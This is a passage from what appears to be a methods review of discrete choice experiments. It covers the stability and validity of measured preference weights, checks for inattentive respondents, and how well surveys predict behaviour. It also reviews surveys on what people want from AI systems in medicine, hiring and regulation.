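Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with the same basic design. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks and passed the attention checks. The patients now differed in up to eight features, including past violent crimes and the risk of rejecting the kidney. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and more often when some features favoured one patient and others favoured the other.

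Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers to repeated cases and the stability of the models fitted to their sessions.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models of each session | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
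| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Little; they continued to use many features |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Continued to use many features but changed their relative weights |

The people who narrowed their attention may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired, and their choices would look the same either way. Consistency also isn't a sign of good judgment, because someone who looks only at years of life gained will hardly ever change an answer.

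In predicting people's choices, neural networks trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for those who were more stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, but this model made more errors than the individual networks for all four groups.

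A higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the wrong weights. If someone gives their usual answer to hard cases 80% of the time, even a model with exactly the right weights will mispredict 20% of those answers. Better evidence that people's weights changed is that, in the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions the researchers analyzed. Ordinary inconsistency wouldn't cause this increase, but growing fatigue might.

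Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination. They argue that it depends on why people changed. A system should take account of a considered change of view but not a lapse in attention, and researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone. They therefore recommend also asking people to explain their decisions. This recommendation matters for proposals to use such weights in allocating kidneys.

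### Building repeats into a survey

The most dependable results are the broad order of the considerations and their approximate weights in a large sample, over days or weeks. Exchange rates and money values need more caution, especially after months or a major event. A single person's answer poorly predicts what that person will choose next time, unless the choice is easy.

A person's estimated weights fall somewhere in between, and the usual methods can make them look steadier than they are. Hierarchical Bayes pulls each person's estimates towards the population average, which partly explains why their estimates from two rounds will be similar. A researcher who wants to know whether individuals have changed should therefore also look at their raw answers.

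A survey can easily check consistency by repeating one or two tasks. Luyten and Kessels, for example, made their third practice question identical to the last of the ten real ones. People are less likely to copy an earlier answer from memory if there are several tasks in between, the options swap positions and the attributes appear in a different order. But if the attributes normally stay in one order, reordering them may itself change some answers.

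The repeated tasks should be neither obvious nor evenly balanced, because nearly everyone repeats an obvious choice, and answers to an evenly balanced one match no more often than they would by chance. Once the researcher has estimated the model, they can calculate how many answers should match and compare that with how many do. If the model predicts 75% agreement and only 58% of answers match, it probably overstates how consistent people are.

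Removing everyone who fails the check can bias the weights. Suppose each person in half of a sample has a 95% chance of choosing A, and each person in the other half has a 60% chance. About 91% of the first half will repeat their answer, compared with 52% of the second. Removing the people who changed their answer would raise the first half's share of the sample from 50% to 64%, and A would look more popular than it is. One changed answer is weak evidence that someone wasn't paying attention, so it is safer to keep these people and report whether the results differ without them.

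To find out whether weights last, researchers have to survey the same people again. A second round after about two weeks mainly tests the survey's reliability, while one after six months or more also tests whether people have changed. Repeating a task within each round helps to separate unreliability from real change, because it shows how much people's answers vary within one sitting. The analysis should include people whose attitudes have changed, and it should compare exchange rates between rounds, with their margins of error, instead of only testing for a significant difference.

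How much repeat testing is worthwhile depends on the decision. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single session adequate when preferences are likely to be clear or when 80–90% stability is enough, but they advise repeating difficult questions for serious decisions such as who gets a kidney. The developer of an AI assistant could decide in advance how large a change in the results would matter. If the developer would choose the same settings whether users accept three or five extra refusals to avoid one percentage point of errors, a shift from four to four and a half is no reason to change them.

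## Do the measured weights predict what people do?

People may give the same answers twice and still act differently when the choice is real. A respondent who picks the private assistant in every task might subscribe to the cheapest one, because they don't have to pay for what they pick in a survey. Comparing answers with behaviour is the best way to check whether they match, but it is often expensive or impossible, so most researchers start by looking for problems in the answers themselves.

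### Checks inside the survey

Many health surveys include a task with an obviously better option. In the assistant survey, the better option could be free, with 2% errors, 1 wrongful refusal per 100 requests and no stored conversations. The other could cost $20, with 10% errors, 15 wrongful refusals per 100 requests and stored conversations. The gap in utility is 3.90, so the logit predicts that 2% of people will choose the worse assistant by mistake. If the two differed only in their error rates, 2% and 6%, it predicts that 31% would choose the worse one. Even people with sensible weights will therefore sometimes fail such a task, and more often when the better option is only slightly better.

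Failure rates are usually low. They were 9% among 161 Australians in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* and between 3% and 8% among students of four health professions in *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people preferred the worse of two life-saving programmes. One seems to have been careless, choosing the more expensive programme because it "costs less", but most of the eight gave detailed reasons that the researchers did not consider irrational.

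The check also misses many bad answers, since someone who clicks at random will pass a two-option task half the time. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, found that both obvious tasks and repeated ones were unreliable ways to screen respondents. They recommend the root likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to a person's answers. For four answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, it is:

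(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3)^(1/4) = 0.62

Treating every choice as a coin toss would give a root likelihood of 0.50. Calculating the root likelihood doesn't require respondents to complete extra tasks, but a low value may come from either a careless respondent or a careful one whose tastes the model describes badly.

Another check is transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Few surveys contain the three tasks needed to test this. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019) collected test results for 55 data sets. Only three included a transitivity test, and none of those showed failures. A single transitivity test is also weak evidence, because people with fixed weights can fail it almost as often as people clicking at random. With the utilities of assistants A, B and C from the earlier examples, 21% of people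 with fixed weights and independent errors would fail, compared with 25% of people clicking at random.

### People who ignore attributes

Respondents can make a task easier by ignoring some of the attributes, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* explains that this violates the assumption that people trade off every attribute against the others. For example, a discount can't change the choice of someone who ignores price. If half the sample ignored price and the other half had the usual coefficient of −0.04, the average would be −0.02, and private conversations would appear to be worth about $40 a month instead of $20.

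Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, or infer this from a latent class model in which some classes have a coefficient of zero for certain attributes. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* reports results from both methods because earlier research had not settled which is better. Self-reports depend on honesty and memory. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, members of an online panel were more likely to say they had considered everything than people who answered by mail or in an interview, although one might expect interviewers to keep people more engaged. The panel members may have paid more attention, or been less willing to admit that they hadn't. In the latent class method, a coefficient of zero also fits someone who read the attribute and didn't care about it, or who would have cared if the levels had been further apart.

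A few respondents can change the estimates a lot. In *Gender, caste, and heterogeneous farmer preferences for wheat varietal traits*, only 28% of the Indian farmers considered every attribute, and 48% ignored how easily the stalks fall over. About 5% ignored everything except cost, and removing them strongly affected the estimates of what farmers would pay for every trait. But those farmers may have focused on cost because they had little money, not because they were inattentive. If so, the estimates without them describe buyers who are richer on average than the real ones.

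To find people who decide on one attribute alone, researchers usually check whether a person always chose the option with the best level of that attribute. *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A*, a survey with seven tasks, used this check and also compared the coefficients in the full model with those in a model containing only one attribute. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting* counted respondents only if they also ranked the attribute first in a separate question. The extra evidence helps because the pattern can arise by chance. Someone who considers every attribute but picks the more accurate assistant three times out of four will pick it in all of seven tasks 13% of the time, and in all of twelve 3% of the time.

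MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, used a latent class model to separate people who decided on one attribute from the rest. In their 12-task survey, a person had to choose according to the same attribute in 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the attribute, before the estimated probability that they were deciding on it alone reached 50%. Among people who traded attributes off against each other, two coefficients differed significantly from those in a model of the whole sample, so people who decided on one attribute may have been biasing the whole-sample weights.

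### Why deleting "irrational" answers is risky

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, warn that deleting such responses can remove valid preferences and leave an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 80 of 100 people have the usual coefficients and the other 20 choose private conversations whatever the price. If privacy costs an extra $20 a month, half of the 80 and all of the 20 will pay for it, which is 60% of the sample. A researcher who deletes the 20 because they never trade privacy for a lower price will remove the people who care most about privacy and report 50%.

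People who fail a check may also have good reasons. Of the 201 people surveyed by MacDonald and colleagues, 34 failed at least one check, and about 40% of those gave explanations other than ignoring attributes or taking shortcuts. As with repeated tasks, it is safer to report the weights with and without the people who fail. Removing those who failed the obvious task changed nothing in the Australian medication survey, but the wheat survey shows that the difference can be large.

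Researchers also use tutorials and practice tasks to prevent bad answers, but these can influence the weights too. According to *Guidance or Misdirection?*, practice tasks can anchor people on the first levels they see and so shift estimates of what they would pay.

### Predicting who will use a service

People can pass all of these checks and still not do what they said they would. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies that compared predictions from DCEs with what the same people later did, such as whether they had a test or accepted a treatment. It reported that the models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who used a service (sensitivity) and 34% of those who didn't (specificity).

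About 76% of the people in these studies used the service on offer. For 100 such people, the pooled figures imply roughly the following:

| | Predicted to use it | Predicted not to use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it | 67 | 9 | 76 |
| Did not use it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The models identified most of the users but also wrongly predicted that two-thirds of the non-users would use the service. Their predictions were correct for 75% of people, while predicting that everyone would use the service would have been correct for 76%. The surveys did contain some information, since 81% of the predicted users used the service, compared with 53% of the predicted non-users.

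Quaife and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.60, which combines the two kinds of error. It is roughly the chance that a model will give a higher predicted probability of use to a randomly chosen user than to a randomly chosen non-user. Guessing would give 0.50 and perfect prediction would give 1.

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the analysis with ten studies. Sensitivity was 89%, specificity 52% and the area under the curve 0.81. However, three of the studies came from one research team, and without them sensitivity was 85% and specificity 39%, not much better than in the earlier analysis. The next table gives results for some of the services, calculated from the paper's counts. The last column shows how many predictions would have been right if the researchers had predicted the more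 common outcome for everyone.

| Service | Predicted use | Actual use | Predictions right | Right with the same prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands, 2019 | 61% | 63% | 94% | 63% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands, 2019 | 93% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands, 2022 | 98% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Preventive tuberculosis treatment, Canada | 87% | 75% | 83% | 75% |
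| Heart health check in a pharmacy, Scotland | 82% | 29% | 43% | 71% |
| Talk with a pharmacist about alcohol, Thailand | 33% | 27% | 55% | 73% |

The models beat the uniform prediction in only six of the 12 data sets in the analysis. The comparison slightly favors the uniform prediction, because nobody knows before a service exists whether most people will use it. The Scottish result is still a serious failure, because a planner who relied on it would have prepared for almost three times as many people as came.

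The first two rows come from *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, by de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues. They ran six DCEs about flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening, with different numbers of options per task and 1,200 respondents for each topic. They predicted overall use correctly with any of these numbers of options, as long as the model allowed for differences in both taste and consistency. The most promising combination, three options per task and a more complex model, correctly predicted over 93% of individual choices.

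This is the best evidence that a DCE can predict what individuals will do, but it doesn't necessarily show that the measured weights are accurate. Respondents' general attitude to vaccination or screening and their experience with it seemed crucial to the predictions. Part of the accuracy may therefore come from knowing who had accepted a vaccine before, rather than how people weigh its effectiveness against its side effects. Huls and de Bekker-Grob also couldn't repeat this success in their 2022 study of bowel cancer screening, where a related model identified only 3 of the 48 people who didn't take part.

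Zhang and colleagues found higher sensitivity for prevention than for treatment, and higher specificity when the survey took place in a clinical setting, where the decision may feel more real. Specificity was also higher with complex models, but only de Bekker-Grob's team used them, so something else about its studies may explain the difference. All of these patterns are uncertain because there are so few studies.

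### Hypothetical bias and its remedies

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose in a survey and what they choose when the consequences are real. Quaife and colleagues cite three reviews of willingness to pay, mostly about transport, in which the median bias ranged from 25% to 300%. If private conversations were worth $20 a month, an overstatement in that range would produce an estimate between $25 and $80.

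Besides hypothetical bias, predictions can be wrong because a survey leaves out something that affects real choices. When Dutch researchers predicted where breast cancer patients would have surgery, the model predicted that 58.5% would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care. Only 21.7% did, and most chose other hospitals that were nearby. Other people's opinions can also outweigh the attributes. In another study by de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, partners, relatives, friends and health professionals had far more influence on mothers' decisions about childhood vaccination than the features of the vaccine did.

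One simple remedy for hypothetical bias is "cheap talk", a short text in which researchers warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask them to answer as if the money were real. Quaife and colleagues report mixed results for cheap talk and for attempts to convince respondents that their answers will have consequences.

Making one choice real seems to work better. In *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world*, participants chose among three kinds of granola in nine tasks, and their answer to one task, picked at random afterward, determined an actual purchase. Since any task might count, people have a reason to answer all of them truthfully. Earlier experiments of this kind produced lower estimates of willingness to pay or more accurate sales forecasts than hypothetical surveys did. The method requires products that exist. A company could sell respondents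 a month's subscription to an assistant with or without stored conversations, but not to one with an error rate that no model has yet achieved.

A realistic "neither" option, or opt-out, lets people turn down both alternatives, as they often can in life, but its effect on money values is unpredictable. *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* found that adding one to a survey about a lifestyle programme lowered the value of a more general exercise schedule from €44 to €19 a year but raised the value of individual consultations from €114 to €134. An opt-out also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of use. Twelve of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed had one, including the Scottish study that badly overestimated use.

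### When uptake is wrong but the weights are right

The relative weights can be right even when the predictions of uptake are wrong. With a utility of −2.00 for "neither", the earlier example predicted that 49% would choose assistant A, 20% B and 31% neither. Suppose people are actually more reluctant to subscribe to anything, so the utility of "neither" is 0. Then 16% choose A, 7% B and 77% neither. Uptake is 23% rather than the predicted 69%, but A still gets 71% of the subscribers, and one percentage point of errors is still worth four wrongful refusals.

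This works only if the bias affects all the assistants equally. If people spend imaginary money too freely, and the survey estimates a price coefficient of −0.04 when the true one is −0.08, every money value is twice as high as it should be, though the exchange rate between errors and refusals is still correct. If people exaggerate their concern for privacy because it sounds responsible, every exchange rate involving privacy is wrong.

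Quaife and colleagues believe that DCEs predict relative effects much more reliably than absolute levels of use. But none of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether the exchange rates between attributes matched real behaviour, so the best evidence comes from political science.

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, so researchers know what information they had. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared the results with a survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. They randomly assigned each person to one of five survey formats and showed them invented applicants who differed in the same seven attributes. They also tried one format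 on students and staff at a Swiss university. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the estimates of 21 effects were from those in the real votes.

| Format | Average gap | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| Two applicants described in text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
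| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant described in text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | not possible |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The best survey format reproduced this gap almost exactly. The format closest to the leaflets, a text description of one applicant, showed no significant gap. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that comparing two people made respondents pay more attention. Inattention matters because respondents who accept everyone without reading shrink every estimated effect towards zero.

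Most effects in the real votes were small, so an average gap of two points is less impressive than it sounds. Reproducing the large penalty for origin is stronger evidence, especially as respondents had a reason to hide their prejudice and the survey took place more than ten years after the votes. The same format underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting 21% when the actual rate was 37%. The university sample also shows that a good format can't make up for asking the wrong people, since it revealed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

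A German study found nearly the opposite pattern. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 invented applications to employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, 480 of the same employers each assessed eight similar applicants in a survey and said which they would invite to the next stage. The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey, but the applicants' features had quite different effects in the two settings.

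| Feature | Effect on real invitations | Effect in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish instead of German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Some college without a degree, instead of none | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |

A wish to look good may have led employers to hide their discrimination, but it can't easily explain the result for college. The match also didn't improve when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who seemed less concerned with making a good impression, or only at those who put more effort into the survey. Employers first rated applicants one at a time, which is not the standard DCE format. Even so, the study shows that relative weights can be wrong when the overall level is about right.

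### What would validate a moral weight?

For something people buy, the developer can check the weights against sales. If the survey implies that half of users would pay $20 a month for private conversations, the developer can offer that option and count how many users buy it. But no user individually chooses how often AI assistants in general should refuse requests that might harm strangers, so there are no sales to check those weights against.

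Votes are one substitute, as in Switzerland, but few ballots vary one feature at a time. Official decisions are another. Linley and Hughes gave a DCE to 41 past and present members of a committee that appraises new medicines in Wales, and the resulting model correctly predicted 64% of the committee's actual decisions. A better match would show that members apply the weights they state, but not that those weights are good.

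Behaviour may not be the right standard for judging the weights. The German employers' survey answers poorly predicted whom they would invite, but most people would consider those answers a better guide than the employers' behaviour to how much a Turkish name should count. An AI system that learned its weights from that behaviour would learn to discriminate. Forster and Neugebauer recommend using such surveys to study moral judgments, which is closer to the surveys' original purpose, rather than to predict behaviour.

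Researchers can still test whether people stand by a moral weight. They could promise to divide a real donation between two charities according to one randomly chosen answer, which gives respondents a reason to take the trade-off seriously. They could also compare the weights with the same people's ratings of an AI system's responses, although a rating usually has no more consequences than a survey answer. And they could show respondents the rule their answers imply, such as accepting ten more wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer, and a few cases it would decide. If many respondents then reject the rule, the developer shouldn't build it into the assistant, even if it accurately predicts their answers to further survey questions.

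## What people say they want from AI systems

Researchers have recently used choice experiments to find out what people want from AI systems that diagnose illnesses, assess loans, teach or screen job applicants, and how they want governments to regulate AI. Privacy comes first in one survey and last in several others. Differences in what respondents had to choose between explain much of the disagreement between the surveys.

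### Eleven ethical principles

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They took 11 principles from a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and described each with a heading and two or three short phrases. For privacy, for example, people read that the system respected users' privacy and kept their data secure. Each person imagined using AI in one setting (medical treatment, a loan application or a course) and chose between two systems 11 times. Each system was described by four of the principles, picked at random.

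The table gives the coefficients for the whole sample and for three of the countries. Americans differed significantly from the average only in giving more weight to trust.

| Principle | All | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.076 | 0.372 |
| Fairness | 0.176 | 0.223 | 0.141 | 0.172 |
| Transparency | 0.155 | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.216 |
| Trust | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.139 |
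| Avoiding harm | 0.144 | 0.196 | 0.039 | 0.361 |
| Responsibility | 0.124 | 0.161 | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Dignity | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.135 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| Freedom | 0.049 | 0.023 | −0.053 | 0.096 |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Solidarity | 0 (reference) | −0.011 | 0.010 | −0.038 |

Privacy, fairness and transparency rank highest, but the average preferences are weak. Based on the coefficients for the whole sample, people would choose a system with the four most popular principles over one with the four least popular only 64% of the time. The root likelihood is 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance.

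The order also depended on the setting. Avoiding harm mattered much more in medicine than in the other two settings, and fairness ranked first for loans. In education, fairness, transparency and avoiding harm all mattered less than average.

Respondents in China had smaller coefficients than those in Germany for all the leading principles. One reason could be that they answered less carefully, since the researchers recruited them through a different survey company from everyone else. But China's coefficients for fairness and transparency are about two-thirds of Germany's, while its coefficient for avoiding harm is only a fifth, so priorities seem to differ too. Translation may explain part of this difference. The German heading for avoiding harm means "no harm" but the Chinese one means "no malice", which people may take for granted in a machine, although the phrases under the two headings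 match.

### A ranking without exchange rates

Each system in this survey either listed a principle or didn't, so the principles had no levels. The answers can't show how many more errors people would accept for better privacy, because the survey included no error rates or degrees of privacy. It is also unclear what respondents assumed about a system that didn't list privacy. Someone who expected such a system to sell their data would choose privacy more often than someone who expected the law to protect them anyway, even if both cared equally about privacy.

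Ratios of the coefficients don't help either, because they depend on which principle is set at zero. Every system listed exactly four principles, so adding 1 to all 11 coefficients would raise every system's utility by 4 and leave the predictions unchanged. Carroll and colleagues set solidarity at zero, which makes the coefficient for privacy 3.0 times the one for beneficence. If they had set sustainability at zero instead, the ratio would be 3.5. Like the object case of best-worst scaling, the survey ranks the principles but doesn't show whether people care about any of them.

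This affects how to read the study's most striking result, which comes from a latent class model with four groups. The last column shows how often each group would choose a system that listed the group's favourite principle over one that listed solidarity instead, if the other three principles were the same.

| Group, as the researchers named it | Share of people | Favourite principle | Chance of choosing it over solidarity |
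|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness | 64% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |
| Safety conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group trusts institutions to oversee AI, so regulation and legal liability might suit these people better than a choice of ethical features. A preference of 52 to 48 is weak evidence for this. Nearly equal coefficients could mean that people don't care about the principles, value all 11 equally, or click at random. Varying the number of principles listed for each system would help distinguish these explanations. People who valued all the principles would choose a system that listed four over one that listed only one, while the others would have no reason to.

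The latent class model fitted the answers much better than plain logit, so tastes clearly varied. Neither people's general attitude to AI nor how much they thought they knew about it significantly predicted which of the model's groups they belonged to. The researchers' mixed logit fitted worse than plain logit. Plain logit is a special case of mixed logit, so this shouldn't happen, and something probably went wrong in the estimation.

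### Why privacy comes first in one survey and last in others

Accuracy was not among the 11 principles. The closest was the phrase "predictable and reliable" under trust. Most choice experiments on medical AI include some measure of effectiveness, the attribute that most often ranked first in the review by Zhang and colleagues. Privacy didn't rank first in any of the 30 applications they covered, and it ranked last in eight, four of which were scenarios in a single Australian study.

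*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) used no choice tasks, and its results were different again. It analysed the few sentences of instructions that each of 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an AI language model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and only 2% asked for privacy.

| Study | What "privacy" meant | What it competed with | Result |
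|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | A general principle | Ten other principles, but not accuracy | First |
| Vo and colleagues' repeated object-case survey | A general item, with data security | 19 other considerations, including accuracy | Among the most important |
| DCEs in Zhang and colleagues' review | Usually a specific rule about data | Often accuracy, cost and convenience | Never first, last in 8 of 30 applications |
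| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Whatever respondents had in mind | Anything they thought of | 2% asked for it |

These results are compatible. Privacy can lead a list of principles and still matter less to a patient than a correct diagnosis. Results also depend on how a survey defines privacy. In an Australian study of breast screening, the options were to use women's data only for their own care, or also for research and to improve screening. Women would wait 0.7 minutes longer for each extra percentage point of accuracy, but wouldn't wait any longer to keep their data out of research. They may not have considered such research an invasion of privacy. The 2% also doesn't show that the other 98% are indifferent, because the question was about the model's personality and behaviour, which gave people little reason to think about what the company does with their data.

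The same caution applies to effectiveness, whose lead depends partly on the levels used. Zhang and colleagues cite a Chinese survey in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but diagnosis time only from 0 to 30 minutes, which may have made speed look less important. Effectiveness also didn't always rank first. Usability features ranked first in four of seven applications that help people make decisions, and responsibility ranked first in surveys of the Danish and Singaporean public, although both surveys included effectiveness.

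All 27 papers in the review reported their levels, so readers can usually check them for problems. But only 14 described how they randomised the survey, and only 15 reported how well their model performed. Four papers reported every item on the DIRECT checklist, and the others reported at least half.

The open-ended answers also show that people can mean different things by the same word. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. In a choice experiment, an attribute called "truthful" would be as hard to interpret as one called "fair". The study's categories are themselves uncertain, since two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49).

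### Accuracy and procedure in hiring

People may want explanations and appeals for their own sake or only because these catch mistakes. To find out which, researchers also have to vary how many mistakes the systems make. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment that did this. In it, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between systems that might judge their applications. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and they also differed in who made the decision and which of four other features they offered.

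The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system, and how large a cut in wrongful rejections would raise that chance by the same amount.

| Feature | Effect on choice | Equivalent cut in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points | 20 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points | 18 points |
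| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points | 11 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points | 9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points | 9 points |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 points | 5 points |

The last column assumes that each percentage point of errors has the same effect. This fits the answers well, because people chose 64% of the systems with a 10% error rate, 50% of those with a 20% rate and 36% of those with a 30% rate. Wang and colleagues caution that effects on choice probabilities aren't exchange rates, so the equivalents are only a rough guide. Even so, they are closer to what a designer needs than a ranking of principles is.

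At a 30% error rate, appeals could reverse the wrongful rejection of up to three times as many qualified applicants as at 10%. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, the effect of offering one should be larger at 30%. It grew by only 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues decided to count any change of less than 5 points as negligible. The changes in the effects of the bias audit and the option of a human evaluation were also negligible by this test. The change in the effect of having a human decide was not, but that effect fell at the highest error rate instead of rising.

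Wang and colleagues conclude that the results fit the view that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake. The evidence against a purely practical motive is good, but other explanations remain. Applicants may doubt that appeals work in a company whose system makes many mistakes. They may also have chosen whichever system had more features marked "Available", without considering how an appeal and the error rate interact. One participant in Whitty and colleagues' think-aloud study similarly chose by counting good features. Adding a level with almost no wrongful rejections would make the test stronger, because an appeal would then have almost nothing to correct.

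### Choosing between regulations

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had only three features: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

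People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. When two proposals differed in their aim, people chose the one aimed at safety about 60% of the time. On average, people also preferred rules developed by governments over those developed by firms, and international rules over national ones, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as large as the one for safety. They also varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

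People chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%. This gap of 11.6 points is almost as large as the effect of safety. It suggests that some people paid little attention, but it doesn't favour safety or innovation, because both appeared equally often in each position. If about 12% of respondents always picked the first proposal and position didn't affect anyone else, the gap would be the same, and the effect of safety among everyone else would be about 13.6 points. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

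The order in which people saw the topics gives more reason to doubt the smaller effects. The preference for governments over firms was 4 points stronger for the second topic than for the first, and 3 points stronger for the third than for the first. The average preference was only about 3 points, so it must have been close to zero for the first topic. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

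With only three features, the researchers could test whether the effects add up. No pair of features interacted significantly. When the researchers also allowed all three features to interact, the combination of safety and government control gained an extra 2.3 points, which is small compared with the effect of safety and could be due to chance. Adding the separate effects therefore seems adequate here, though not necessarily for more complicated laws.

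The wording may have favored the safety aim because only that aim mentioned people. It was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", while the other was to strengthen "technological innovation in AI". The researchers tried to correct for this by describing the benefits and risks of AI before each topic, but a proposal to speed up new medical treatments might still have done better than one for "innovation". The survey also didn't specify amounts for either aim, so it can't show how much innovation people would give up for a given reduction in harm.

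### Users, applicants and citizens

In several of the surveys, people seemed to want a human to remain involved. Job seekers valued this about as much as a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. In Zhang and colleagues' review, Australians would pay about $79 for AI that assisted with radiation therapy instead of acting autonomously, and tuberculosis patients in China would pay $3.25 for support from AI and a doctor instead of AI alone. These amounts aren't comparable because the services and payments differ. It is also unclear how accurate people assumed the humans were. For instance, Wang and colleagues didn't give an error rate for the human evaluation that applicants could request, and some applicants might want it less if they learned that it made more mistakes than the AI.

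The surveys also differ in whom people were choosing for. Carroll and colleagues asked which system people would prefer for their own treatment, loan or course. They suggest that developers of health systems for Western users can give sustainability and solidarity a lower priority, because users do. But solidarity included respect for workers' rights, and sustainability included protecting the environment, so both mostly benefit people other than the user. A patient's choice of a system for their own treatment doesn't show how much they think those other people should count. The regulation survey comes closer to measuring that, because it asked people to judge rules for everyone.

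People may also be willing to use a system they don't approve of. On a five-point scale, the job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, but their belief that such employers have the right to use it this way averaged 2.85. An employer could attract plenty of applicants even if many of them considered its hiring system illegitimate.

The open-ended answers deal most directly with how an assistant should behave, and they conflict on some points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted 131 people who wanted AI to seem human and 76 who didn't. They also counted 106 who wanted restrictions on what it will say or do and 38 who opposed them. Others wanted restrictions they could override after a warning, or wanted AI to behave one way by default and another way on request. A choice experiment could turn these wishes into levels, such as an assistant that always refuses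 a certain kind of request, one that refuses unless the user confirms, and one that never refuses. It would also have to specify who might be harmed, because people may want to override warnings about risks to themselves but not want strangers to override warnings about risks to others.

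## Using measured weights to guide an AI system's decisions

To use measured weights in an AI system, someone has to combine them across respondents and write a rule that applies them to new cases. Researchers have tried this for self-driving cars and for allocating donated organs, where a system may have to favour one person over another.

### The Moral Machine

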